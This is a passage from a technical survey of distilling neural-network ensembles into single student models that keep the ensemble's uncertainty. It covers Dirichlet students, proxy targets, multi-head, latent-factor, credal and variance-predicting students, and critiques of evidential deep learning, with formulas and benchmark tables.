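$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k\Bigl(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_{m,k}\Bigr)$$

The logarithm makes this slope sensitive to tiny probabilities. A change from 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 has no practical effect on a prediction, but it changes the logarithm as much as a change from 0.9 to 0.09 does.

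One of the paper's test cases has 1,000 classes. The untrained student starts with every Dirichlet parameter at 1, and the ensemble gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the other 999. The formulas give the following slopes, ignoring signs.

| Loss | Likely class | Each unlikely class | All unlikely classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distillation | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
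| Dirichlet likelihood | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8,600 |
| Reverse divergence from a Dirichlet target | 164,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

With the Dirichlet likelihood, the unlikely classes together have more than a thousand times the slope of the likely one. Training therefore goes into fitting the distribution of negligible probabilities, and Ryabinin and colleagues found that the imbalance persists later in training. With ten classes, the ratio is only 27. The ratio between the slopes matters more than their absolute sizes in the table, because the learning rate can compensate for the sizes.

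### The proxy target

Their solution, which produces the last row of the table, has two parts. The first replaces the members' separate predictions with a proxy target, a Dirichlet distribution that summarises them. Its mean comes from the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$, and its precision from an approximation by Thomas Minka:

$$\tilde\beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_k \bar p_k\Bigl(\ln\bar p_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_{m,k}\Bigr)}, \qquad \beta_k = \bar p_k\,\tilde\beta_0 + 1$$

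The sum in the denominator is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\bar p$ to the members, also known as reverse mutual information. Ryabinin and colleagues use it to measure how much the members disagree. Greater disagreement lowers the target's precision.

For input C, the sum is 0.020 nats, which gives a precision of 24.5 and target parameters of about 13.2 each. For input B, the sum is 0.83 nats, which gives a precision of 0.6 and parameters of 1.3 each. The target for B is a low hump centered on an even split, although no member predicted anything close to an even split. Ryabinin and colleagues accept this kind of distortion because they want the student to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction and its ranking of inputs by disagreement, not the exact shape of the spread.

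The second part of the solution is to minimise the reverse divergence, from the student's distribution to the target, because the forward divergence has the same problem with unlikely classes as the likelihood. Adding 1 to every Dirichlet parameter of both the student and the target keeps the digamma function's inputs above 1, since the function changes very steeply below that.

Apart from a constant, the new loss for one input is

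$$\tilde\beta_0\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\text{student}}\Bigl[-\sum_k\bar p_k\ln p_k\Bigr] + \text{KL}\bigl(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The first term pulls the student towards the ensemble's average prediction, and the second pulls it towards the flat distribution. Because $\tilde\beta_0$ multiplies the first term, the pull towards the average is stronger where the members agree more.

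### Calibration and error ranking

The table gives results from 2019 for ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks and for Dirichlet students with the same architecture trained with the original likelihood loss. The AUROC measures how well disagreement separates LSUN scene photographs from ordinary test images. A single network has no disagreement, so its AUROC uses entropy instead.

| Measure | Training images | Single network | Ensemble | Dirichlet student | Student with extra images |
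|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| ECE | CIFAR-100 | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| ECE | TinyImageNet | 0.183 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | CIFAR-10 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | CIFAR-100 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.740 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | TinyImageNet | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
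| AUROC for LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| AUROC for LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| AUROC for LSUN | TinyImageNet | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.703 |

Without extra images, the Dirichlet student on CIFAR-100 closed 54% of the calibration gap between the single network and the ensemble, compared with 14% for average distillation. However, its negative log-likelihood was 1.14, only slightly better than the single network's 1.16 and worse than the 1.06 from average distillation.

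For a router meant to catch the model's own mistakes, the benefit is small. On CIFAR-100, the student's rejection ratio was about halfway between the single network's and the ensemble's, but those two differ by only 0.025, and the student's results varied by up to 0.007 between runs. These ratios also use the confidence of the mean prediction rather than disagreement. When mutual information was used instead to detect the same student's mistakes, average precision fell from 68% to 63%, so mutual information should supplement confidence rather than replace it.

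The gain is larger for unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student detected LSUN scenes with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.738 for the average student. Much of this improvement remained when detection used only the entropy of the Dirichlet student's mean prediction and ignored the disagreement, which gave an AUROC of 0.806.

On ImageNet, Ryabinin and colleagues found that the Dirichlet student and the average student both classified 77% of ordinary test images correctly, with an ECE of 0.016. The Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the average student on unusual images. Its ECE on distorted photographs was 0.045, the same as the ensemble's. On artistic versions of the ImageNet classes, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.098 for the ensemble and 0.161 for the average student.

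The 1 added to each parameter may contribute to this. Suppose the exponentials of the student's logits add up to 9,000, with 90% on one class. Adding 1 to the parameter for each of the 1,000 classes lowers the confidence in that class from 0.90 to 0.81. If the exponentials add up to only 1,000, the confidence falls to 0.45. An unfamiliar image that produces small logits therefore gets a less confident prediction, even if the exponentials are in the same proportions.

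That helps a router with a fixed threshold, but the ranking of images by entropy did not improve. Ryabinin and colleagues used entropy to separate ordinary test images from three other sets: the distorted photographs, the artistic versions and the photographs that classifiers mislabel. The Dirichlet student did slightly worse than the average student on all three. Its AUROC on the artistic images was 0.837, compared with 0.839 for the average student.

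### Where the student loses the disagreement

Distillation could lose an ensemble's disagreement because a Dirichlet distribution can't represent it, or because the student doesn't learn to predict the right distribution for a new image. To distinguish these causes, Ryabinin and colleagues also scored the proxy target. They ran the ensemble on each test image, summarised its predictions as a Dirichlet distribution (the proxy target) and computed the disagreement from that distribution. The table gives the AUROC for using disagreement to separate four sets of unusual images from ordinary ones.

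| Unusual images | Ensemble | Proxy target | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O (objects from unknown classes) | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.532 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers mislabel) | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.846 |
| ImageNet-C (distorted photographs) | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.769 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.814 |

The proxy did about as well as the ensemble on every set, so converting the predictions to a Dirichlet distribution lost almost nothing. This is partly by design, because the formula for the proxy's precision contains the disagreement score. On ImageNet-O the student's AUROC was 0.095 below the ensemble's, so nearly all of the loss arose when the student was learning, and a more flexible distribution would not have prevented it.

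The student lost the ensemble's disagreement signal on ImageNet-O, the only one of the four sets where disagreement worked better than the ensemble's entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.546.

The translation results are more encouraging. The student learned from the same ten English-to-German models as the average student, again on ordinary training examples. It scored 29.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, compared with 29.4 for the average student, 28.8 for a single model and 30.1 for the ensemble. The next table gives the AUROC for detecting unusual inputs.

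| Unusual input | Ensemble, entropy | Student, entropy | Ensemble, disagreement | Student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with scrambled words | 0.837 | 0.783 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.678 | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.785 |
| German | 0.395 | 0.383 | 0.824 | 0.709 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0.736 | 0.601 |

The student's entropy usually ranked French and German sentences as less uncertain than ordinary English ones. Its disagreement measure ranked all four kinds of unusual input as more uncertain, although it lost part of the ensemble's signal for the foreign languages. This difference is the clearest case for distilling the ensemble's spread as well as its average.

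For ranking poor translations, the student's disagreement had no such advantage. Its prediction rejection ratio was 0.358, about the same as with the student's entropy (0.359) or a single model's entropy (0.360). The ensemble's ratios were lower, at 0.302 with entropy and 0.260 with disagreement. For a company that only wants to send bad translations to a human, distillation would improve the translations but not the ranking used to choose which ones to send.

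### The spiral experiment

A two-dimensional experiment shows what can go wrong far from the training data. Malinin and colleagues generated 1,000 points for each of three classes, arranged as spiral arms that grow noisier towards their ends. They trained 100 small networks on these points, then distilled the networks into a Dirichlet student using the same data.

The student's error rate was 12.5%, compared with 12.4% for the ensemble and 13.2% for a typical member. Near the spirals, the student also separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, with high aleatoric uncertainty where the arms overlap. Far from the spirals, where there were no training data, the ensemble's members disagreed, but the student's disagreement score was low in large areas.

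As in average distillation, the cause is that the members mostly agreed about the points they had trained on, so the student saw little disagreement to learn from. This explanation fits an error bound that Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove for a related kind of student in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*. The bound grows with the distance between a new input and the nearest transfer example, provided that the functions involved are reasonably smooth.

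Malinin and colleagues then added a thick ring of points around the spirals and recorded the ensemble's predictions there. With these auxiliary data, the student's uncertainty was high far from the spirals, as it should be, and its error rate hardly changed. Surrounding the data is easy in two dimensions, but photographs can be unfamiliar in far more ways than any set of auxiliary images covers.

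In the image experiments, the CIFAR-10 student used CIFAR-100 photographs as auxiliary data, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet students used CIFAR-10 photographs. The auxiliary images raised the AUROC for detecting LSUN images from 0.922 to 0.938 for the CIFAR-10 student and from 0.838 to 0.865 for the CIFAR-100 student. For the TinyImageNet student, they did not change the AUROC for LSUN and slightly lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, from 0.767 to 0.753.

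Park and colleagues recommend transfer data that resemble the inputs the student will receive in use. They suggest validation data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used to train the members. A hospital could use recent unlabeled scans. This addresses new cases of the usual kind, but not inputs unlike anything collected so far.

### Why the student overstates uncertainty

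With or without auxiliary images, the CIFAR-10 student matched the ensemble's uncertainty well on ordinary test images but gave higher values on unfamiliar ones. Auxiliary images raised its total and aleatoric uncertainty further. They also brought the distribution of its disagreement scores closer in shape to the ensemble's, though the distribution was still shifted upwards.

Malinin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the Dirichlet distribution and the members' predictions, which may form several clusters or a crescent on unfamiliar images. The likelihood loss is very large if even one member's prediction falls where the student's density is close to zero. To avoid this, the student must spread its distribution over all the clusters and the space between them, which makes it wider than the ensemble's actual spread.

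The overstatement did not harm detection of unfamiliar images, because it moved them further from the ordinary ones in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the student was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble, with an ECE of 0.010 compared with 0.013, but auxiliary images raised the student's ECE to 0.022. The students for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were clearly less well calibrated than their ensembles. A clinic that switches from the ensemble to the student should reset its referral threshold using the student's scores, because with the old threshold it would refer too many unfamiliar cases.

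Fitting a Dirichlet distribution may also be less reliable than imitating each ensemble member separately. Park and colleagues report that Dirichlet students did worse than students trained that way, and they attribute the gap to instability in learning the distribution's parameters.

### Dirichlet networks trained on labels alone

Evidential deep learning avoids the heavy computation of training 20 or more ensemble members by training a single Dirichlet network directly on the labels. In the version described in *probly* (2026), the parameters are again the exponentials of the logits plus 1. The loss combines the expected squared error on the label with a penalty for departing from the flat distribution. The epistemic score is the number of classes divided by the precision, $K/\alpha_0$, which is 1 for a flat distribution and approaches 0 as the precision grows.

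A network trained directly on labels can also output a Dirichlet, but labels don't provide the same information as an ensemble. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin. Someone who sees 7 heads in 10 tosses should be much less sure of the coin's bias than someone who sees 7,000 in 10,000. But if the loss is the expected squared error or log-loss of a probability drawn from the network's distribution, any spread around 0.7 increases the loss, so the best distribution puts all its weight on exactly 0.7 in both cases.

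The penalty for departing from the flat distribution prevents this collapse, but its weight, $\lambda$, determines how uncertain the network appears. For 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that the best distribution had an entropy of 0 bits with $\lambda = 0.00001$ and 8.2 bits with $\lambda = 10$. The flat distribution has about 10 bits on the same scale. In *probly*, $\lambda$ is 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

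Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in the proofs of two of the three theorems in that paper, and one of these theorems no longer holds once corrected. But their own analysis leads to a stronger criticism. For a large group of these methods, the best possible output for an input $x$ is

$$\text{Dir}\Bigl(1 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta(x)\Bigr)$$

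where $\eta(x)$ is the list of true class probabilities. With their default $\lambda$ of 0.0001, an input whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 has target parameters of 7,001 and 3,001, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. In their experiments, accuracy rose with more training data, while the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

The proxy target for distillation has nearly the same form, $1 + \tilde\beta_0\,\bar p$, but $\tilde\beta_0$ comes from the members' disagreement on each input, while $1/\lambda$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Distillation also avoids the difficulty with the coin, because the student learns from several lists of probabilities per input rather than a single label. Bengs and colleagues note that one could fit the parameters to such lists by maximum likelihood, but that ordinary training data don't contain them.

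Defenders of evidential learning mostly argue that it is useful despite theoretical criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, accepts this criticism and treats the method as a heuristic. It uses an entropy term and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks on 100 freshly drawn training sets and compared the spread of these networks' predictions with the uncertainty of evidential networks. The two differed substantially, especially where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues criticize the method but explain its good results similarly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty, which a network can do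 even if the level of its uncertainty is arbitrary.

The loss also does little to ensure a correct ranking, since it sets no target for inputs unlike the training data. Prior networks address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs with a flat distribution as their target. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains that posterior networks instead estimate how densely the training data cover each region of the network's internal features. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for either approach. In a posterior network with two features, the unfamiliar images landed in the same region as the familiar ones, so the density estimate could not separate them.

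Malinin and colleagues compared prior networks with distillation, using the same auxiliary images for both. The prior network for CIFAR-100 was trained to give a flat distribution for every CIFAR-10 image, and its ECE rose to 0.379. The Dirichlet student was trained to match the ensemble's predictions for those images and had an ECE of 0.056. The prior network for TinyImageNet, also trained with CIFAR-10 as its unfamiliar data, detected the closely related CIFAR-100 images perfectly but detected LSUN scenes with an AUROC of only 0.595. Better-chosen auxiliary images would have helped, but distillation doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which images are unfamiliar.

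Shen and colleagues also tested how well the methods rank unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar or corrupted images. Belief matching trains on labels alone.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.943 | 0.706 |
| Student of a 100-network ensemble | 0.933 | 0.757 |
| Student of 100 dropout passes | 0.878 | 0.588 |

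The label-trained network did slightly better than the ensemble's student with ten classes, without needing an ensemble, but with 100 classes the student did better than all six label-trained methods in the comparison.

The student distilled from 100 dropout passes combines distillation and dropout, so it needs one training run for the teacher and one pass per query. It did worse than belief matching on both datasets, and with CIFAR-100 its AUROC for corrupted images was 0.316, well below chance. Without results for the dropout passes themselves, it isn't clear how much of the poor performance came from the teacher and how much from distillation. It does show that a Dirichlet output doesn't guarantee a useful disagreement score.

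## Students with several heads, probability intervals or a direct variance estimate

Besides predicting a Dirichlet distribution, a student can represent an ensemble's disagreement with several outputs that each copy one member, or it can predict the size of the disagreement directly. Most of these designs still require training an ensemble first, but a few do not.

### One head for each member

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) divides the student into a body and several heads. The body contains most of the layers and runs once per query. Each head is a small network that turns the body's output into class probabilities and imitates one particular ensemble member. Mutual information can then be computed from the heads' predictions instead of the members'.

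Training has two phases. In the first, the body and a single head learn the ensemble's average prediction, as in average distillation. Training then continues with $M$ copies of that head, and the loss pairs each head's prediction $q_m$ with one member's prediction $p_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q_m)$$

Each head has its own target, so the members' disagreement affects training, unlike in average distillation. But the heads start the second phase as identical copies, so all their differences have to develop after that point. Tran and colleagues chose this procedure because training sometimes failed to converge without it.

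They tested the design on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of 50 small residual networks. Each head was a copy of the last block of layers. The last column of the table gives the computation per query as a multiple of what one ensemble member needs.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | Average mutual information | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.106 | 50 |
| Average student | 89.3% | 0.360 | none | 1 |
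| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.028 | 1 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.007 | 6.7 |

Hydra had the best accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the three students, but its 50 heads kept only 7% of the ensemble's disagreement. Its mutual information differed from the ensemble's by 0.098 per image on average, only slightly less than the 0.106 that a student with no disagreement would have shown.

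The savings are also smaller than they look. Hydra uses 13% of the ensemble's computation, which is still more than an ordinary five-member ensemble uses, and Hydra stores as many parameters as 14 members. Each extra head adds about 12% of a member's computation, so a student with five heads would use only about 1.5 times the computation of one member.

If disagreement shrank by the same factor on every input, the ranking would stay the same. This roughly happened on a toy dataset of spirals, where Hydra reproduced the ensemble's pattern of disagreement on a slightly smaller scale, but a later comparison on photographs was less favorable.

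### Restoring the variation that small students lose

Park and colleagues argue that small networks vary less than large ones, and that sharing weights between heads reduces the variation further. Their latent factor model therefore builds variation into the student's output. For a task with one numerical output, the student describes the members as random draws from

$$f(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^\top z$$

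where $\mu(x)$ is the mean prediction, $\Phi(x)$ is a short list of numbers, and $z$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The student outputs $\mu$ and $\Phi$. If $\mu(x)$ is 2 and $\Phi(x)$ is (0.3, 0.4), the variance is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A draw of $z = (1, -1)$ gives a prediction of 1.9.

Using the same $z$ for every input produces a complete imaginary member, so the model also captures how the members' errors on different inputs are correlated. For classification, the same method is applied to the logits. One pass through the network gives $\mu$ and $\Phi$, and each further imaginary member requires only a small calculation.

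The method needs a real ensemble. Each member's $z$ is unknown, so training alternates between estimating it from the current student and adjusting the student to make the members' predictions more likely. Hydra's last layer has a similar structure, but it fits fixed weights for each member instead of treating the weights as random. The latent factor student also doesn't grow with the number of members.

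The general idea appeared earlier in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020), which lets the student predict a distribution over whatever parameters the ensemble members output. These can include the parameters of a regression model, which a Dirichlet distribution can't describe.

In regression, the size of the spread can be checked directly by counting how many test values fall within the predicted intervals. Park and colleagues trained 50 networks on Boston house prices, and the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 96.1% of the test values. The latent factor student's intervals contained 92.4% and Hydra's 90.0%. Fifty separate small students, each copying one member, came closest to the ensemble at 94.1%. However, they had about 45,000 parameters in total, while the latent factor student had fewer than 2,000.

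For images, Park and colleagues distilled ensembles of four networks into smaller student networks. The table gives results for models trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC columns show how well mutual information separates three other image collections from the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.2% | 0.009 | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
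| Four separate small students | 92.9% | 0.039 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.796 |
| Hydra | 93.2% | 0.042 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.671 |
| Dirichlet student | 90.9% | 0.021 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Latent factor student | 93.4% | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

Hydra's ranking was much worse than that of the four separate students, although both imitate each member individually. That points to the shared body as the problem. (Hydra's heads were single linear layers here, smaller than the ones Tran and colleagues used, so this may understate what the design can do.)

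The latent factor student nearly matched the ensemble at detecting house numbers. It performed about as well as the Dirichlet student on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but both students performed far worse than the ensemble on TinyImageNet.

The Dirichlet student had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the latent factor student on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although Park and colleagues describe the latter, their own, as consistently the best. On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student's ECE was 0.074 compared with 0.095, but it was much less accurate, at 68% compared with 80%. The CIFAR-100 ensemble was much better calibrated than either student, with an ECE of 0.014. The latent factor student had only a sixtieth of that ensemble's parameters, which makes this a harder test than distilling into a network the size of one member.

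Training the four CIFAR-10 teachers took 10.2 hours, and distilling them took another 4.2. The student's quality depends partly on the transfer data. On the house-price data, distilling with examples that the teachers had not trained on gave a typical error of 2.88, compared with 3.23 for their own training data. Blending pairs of training examples to create new ones raised the error to 3.59.

### Intervals for the class probabilities

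In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) keep only the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class. The intervals between these values define a credal set, which contains every list of class probabilities that fits within them.

To get a single prediction from the intervals, the method starts at the lower end of each one and moves up by the same fraction $\beta$ of its width, choosing $\beta$ so that the probabilities add up to one. With two classes, this gives the midpoint.

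The interval's midpoint can differ from the ensemble's average. Suppose three members give class 1 a probability of 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.02. The average is 0.68, which favors class 1. The interval runs from 0.02 to 0.9 and its midpoint is 0.46, so the fourth member alone changes the credal prediction to class 2.

For ten classes, the student has 21 outputs: ten predicted probabilities, ten interval widths and $\beta$. If $p^*_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the width of its interval, the interval runs from $p^*_k - \beta\Delta_k$ to $p^*_k + (1-\beta)\Delta_k$, cut off at 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy for the predicted probabilities and the squared errors for the widths and $\beta$.

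Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. For input B in the four-member table, where two members give 0.95 and two give 0.05, epistemic uncertainty is 0.71 bits, the same as the mutual information. For the ensemble with one dissenter, it is 0.86 bits, while the mutual information is 0.52. The credal score therefore reacts more strongly to a single unusual member, whose disagreement could be a useful warning or just the result of bad training.

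Wang and colleagues trained 15 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, formed 15 different ensembles of five from them, and distilled each ensemble separately. The AUROC measures detection of house numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 93.5% | 0.015 | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| Single network | 91.8% | 0.064 | none | 0.894 |
| Average student | 92.2% | 0.069 | none | 0.911 |
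| Dirichlet student | 91.1% | 0.038 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
| Credal student | 92.2% | 0.067 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 92.0% | 0.062 | 0.514 | 0.891 |

The credal student detected unfamiliar images better than its own ensemble did. Copying the ensemble's disagreement, however faithfully, can't explain this. Some of the advantage may come from the choice of score, since Wang and colleagues scored the ensemble by mutual information and the student by its intervals. Scoring the ensemble by its own intervals would show how much.

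The advantage also depends on the network. With ResNet-18, the credal student's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.876 for the ensemble's, but the entropy of the plain average student had the highest AUROC, 0.892. With VGG16 and distorted CIFAR-10 images, the credal student's epistemic score and the ensemble's total uncertainty both had an AUROC of 0.965.

Calibration did not improve. The VGG16 credal student had an ECE more than four times the ensemble's and slightly above a single network's. Wang and colleagues point out that ECE measures the calibration of only the single prediction, not the intervals, and they leave better calibration to future work.

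The student classified the CIFAR-10 test set in 2.26 seconds, compared with 2.22 seconds for one ensemble member and five times that for the whole ensemble. Finding the highest and lowest entropies takes little extra time with ten classes or fewer. One training pass through the data took 660 seconds for the student, about as long as for all five members together, so distillation roughly doubled the total training time.

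The experiments cover classification tasks with two and ten classes. With 100 or 1,000 classes, most of the members' probabilities are close to zero, and Wang and colleagues expect that this could make the interval widths hard to learn reliably.

Their two-class experiment comes closer to actual referral. Five networks learned to recognise tumors in images of lymph node tissue from three medical centers, and the test images came from the same centers or from two others with different scanners. Wang and colleagues withheld the most uncertain images first, plotted accuracy against the share withheld, and measured the area under the curve. When they ranked images by epistemic uncertainty, the credal student's area was 97.7% on the familiar scanners and 97.1% on the new ones, compared with 97.4% and 95.9% for the ensemble.

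This is encouraging evidence for routing, though the area depends on overall accuracy as well as on how well the model ranks its mistakes. A student that classifies the new scanners' images more accurately would score higher even if it ranked its mistakes no better than the ensemble ranks its own.

### Predicting the spread as a single number

A router often needs only one uncertainty score per case, and a student can learn that score like any other numerical target. Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023) did this in *DUDES* for the task of labeling every pixel of street scenes. They trained ten networks and averaged their predictions to choose a class for each pixel. The student learned to predict the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities for that class. In the four-member table, this standard deviation would be 0 for input A, 0.45 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D.

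The student has an ordinary output for the classes, trained on the true labels, and a second output for the standard deviation, which adds only 257 parameters to a network of 12 million. The student processed an image in 18.5 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 for a single network and 217 for the ensemble.

The loss for the second output adds 1 to each standard deviation and compares the logarithms. This reduces the weight of pixels with high uncertainty, because the logarithm grows more slowly at higher values, although Landgraf and colleagues say it gives those pixels special attention. The reduction is small, since the standard deviation of a set of probabilities can hardly exceed 0.5.

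Averaged over all classes, the student's standard deviation was 0.108 and the ensemble's 0.106. The two differed by at most 0.03 for 17 of the 19 classes. The largest difference was for bicycles, where the student gave 0.150 and the ensemble 0.108. Class averages can agree even if individual pixels don't, so a more useful test is to remove the most uncertain pixels first and measure the quality of the predictions for the rest.

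With all pixels included, the student scored 73.8% and the ensemble 71.3% on the usual measure of overlap with the true regions. Removing the most uncertain 10% of pixels improved both scores by a similar proportion. With 70% removed, the ensemble scored 92.5% and the student 89.6%, so the ensemble ranked pixels by uncertainty better over part of that range. For a system that refers only a small share of pixels, the student's uncertainty estimates were about as useful as the ensemble's.

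The student's higher starting point comes from its initial weights, which were trained on ImageNet, rather than from distillation. The ensemble members started from random weights. A single network with the same ImageNet start reached 73.7%, while a student with random starting weights reached only 64.6% in the same training time.

An earlier student by Christopher Holder and Muhammad Shafique (2021), which Landgraf and colleagues use for comparison, predicted a standard deviation for every class at every pixel. Its predictions tended to be too low where its teacher was uncertain and too high where its teacher was confident. For trains, the teacher's average was 0.257 and the student's was 0.127, while for vegetation they were 0.028 and 0.055. Any student that can't identify which inputs cause disagreement will predict values closer to the average, because that minimises its expected error.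 Landgraf and colleagues attribute their better results to predicting only one value per pixel, although the two studies also used different networks.

A 2026 genomics study from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory applied the same approach, under the name DEGU, to networks that predict the activity of DNA sequences. The student learns the mean and spread of the ensemble's predictions as separate targets. This suits regression well because both targets are ordinary numbers, so there is no need to choose a distribution over class probabilities.

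Reducing the spread to one number discards all other information about the members. If a DUDES student outputs a standard deviation of 0.2, that number doesn't show whether the alternative class is "truck" or "bus", or whether the disagreement comes from one member or all ten. These details rarely matter for deciding whether to refer a case, but they would help the person who reviews it.

### Avoiding the ensemble

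All of these students depend on a trained ensemble. The alternative that takes the least compute is to use a single network with dropout as the teacher. The student learns to predict the average and spread of that network's outputs across passes, so each query needs one pass instead of perhaps 30. Yichen Shen and others did this in 2021 to estimate uncertainty in real time for computer vision.

However, a student can't be expected to correct a poor teacher's uncertainty estimates. In Wang and colleagues' VGG16 experiment, mutual information from ten dropout passes detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than chance. They suggest that the passes were too similar to one another. A student that reproduced this score perfectly would run faster but detect house numbers no better. The same applies to students of networks whose dropout spread stays flat where data are missing.

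Self-distribution distillation, which Yassir Fathullah and Mark Gales proposed in 2022, merges teacher and student into a single network that is trained once. During training, one branch adds random noise to the network's internal features to produce several predictions for each input, and a second branch learns a Dirichlet distribution that summarises them. Only the second branch is needed at inference, so each query takes one pass. But the noise, like dropout, only perturbs a single solution, so it can't show how much predictions might differ between training runs.

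Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, aim to estimate that variation without training or running an ensemble. They rely on a theory of very wide networks, in which a fixed function $k(x, x')$ measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. This function, the neural tangent kernel, acts as a measure of similarity. Under certain conditions, the variance of an infinitely large ensemble has an exact formula:

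$$\text{Var}(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

Here $X$ stands for all the training inputs. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. Suppose there is one training image and every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. A new image with a similarity of 0.9 to the training image has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the similarity is only 0.1, the variance is 0.99.

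Computing this directly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, or 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images. Zanger and colleagues noticed that ordinary training can replace this inversion. A wide network trained to predict each training input's similarity to $x$ would output exactly the second term at $x$. In the example, the network learns to output 0.9 at the training image and therefore outputs 0.81 at the new one.

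That would require a new network for every query, so the network takes a second input, the context $c$. It learns to predict the similarity between training inputs and many contexts. For a new query, the query serves as both inputs, and subtracting the output from $k(x,x)$ gives the variance in one pass.

The result is exact only for a single known query and an infinitely wide network trained with a squared loss, a special starting point and infinitely small steps. Sharing one network between contexts adds another approximation. In practice, Zanger and colleagues also compute the similarities from the last-layer features of an untrained network.

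They tested the method on four small-image datasets, which show digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters. Each model was trained on one dataset and had to detect images from the others, as well as distorted images from its own.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.4% | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 96.9% | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 97.2% | 0.940 |
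| Random network distillation | 96.2% | 0.944 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.3% | 0.966 |
| The same, with altered training images as extra contexts | 96.3% | 0.982 |

Another version used unlabeled images from the test collections as contexts and reached 0.986. That figure applies only if someone knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Doing better than an ensemble at this task doesn't show that contextual similarity distillation estimates an ensemble's variance. Random network distillation also did slightly better than an ensemble of 15 networks, and it isn't designed to estimate variance. It trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and treats a large imitation error as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The direct evidence that contextual similarity distillation estimates ensemble variance is a two-dimensional example in which its estimates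 resemble the variance of 100 trained networks.

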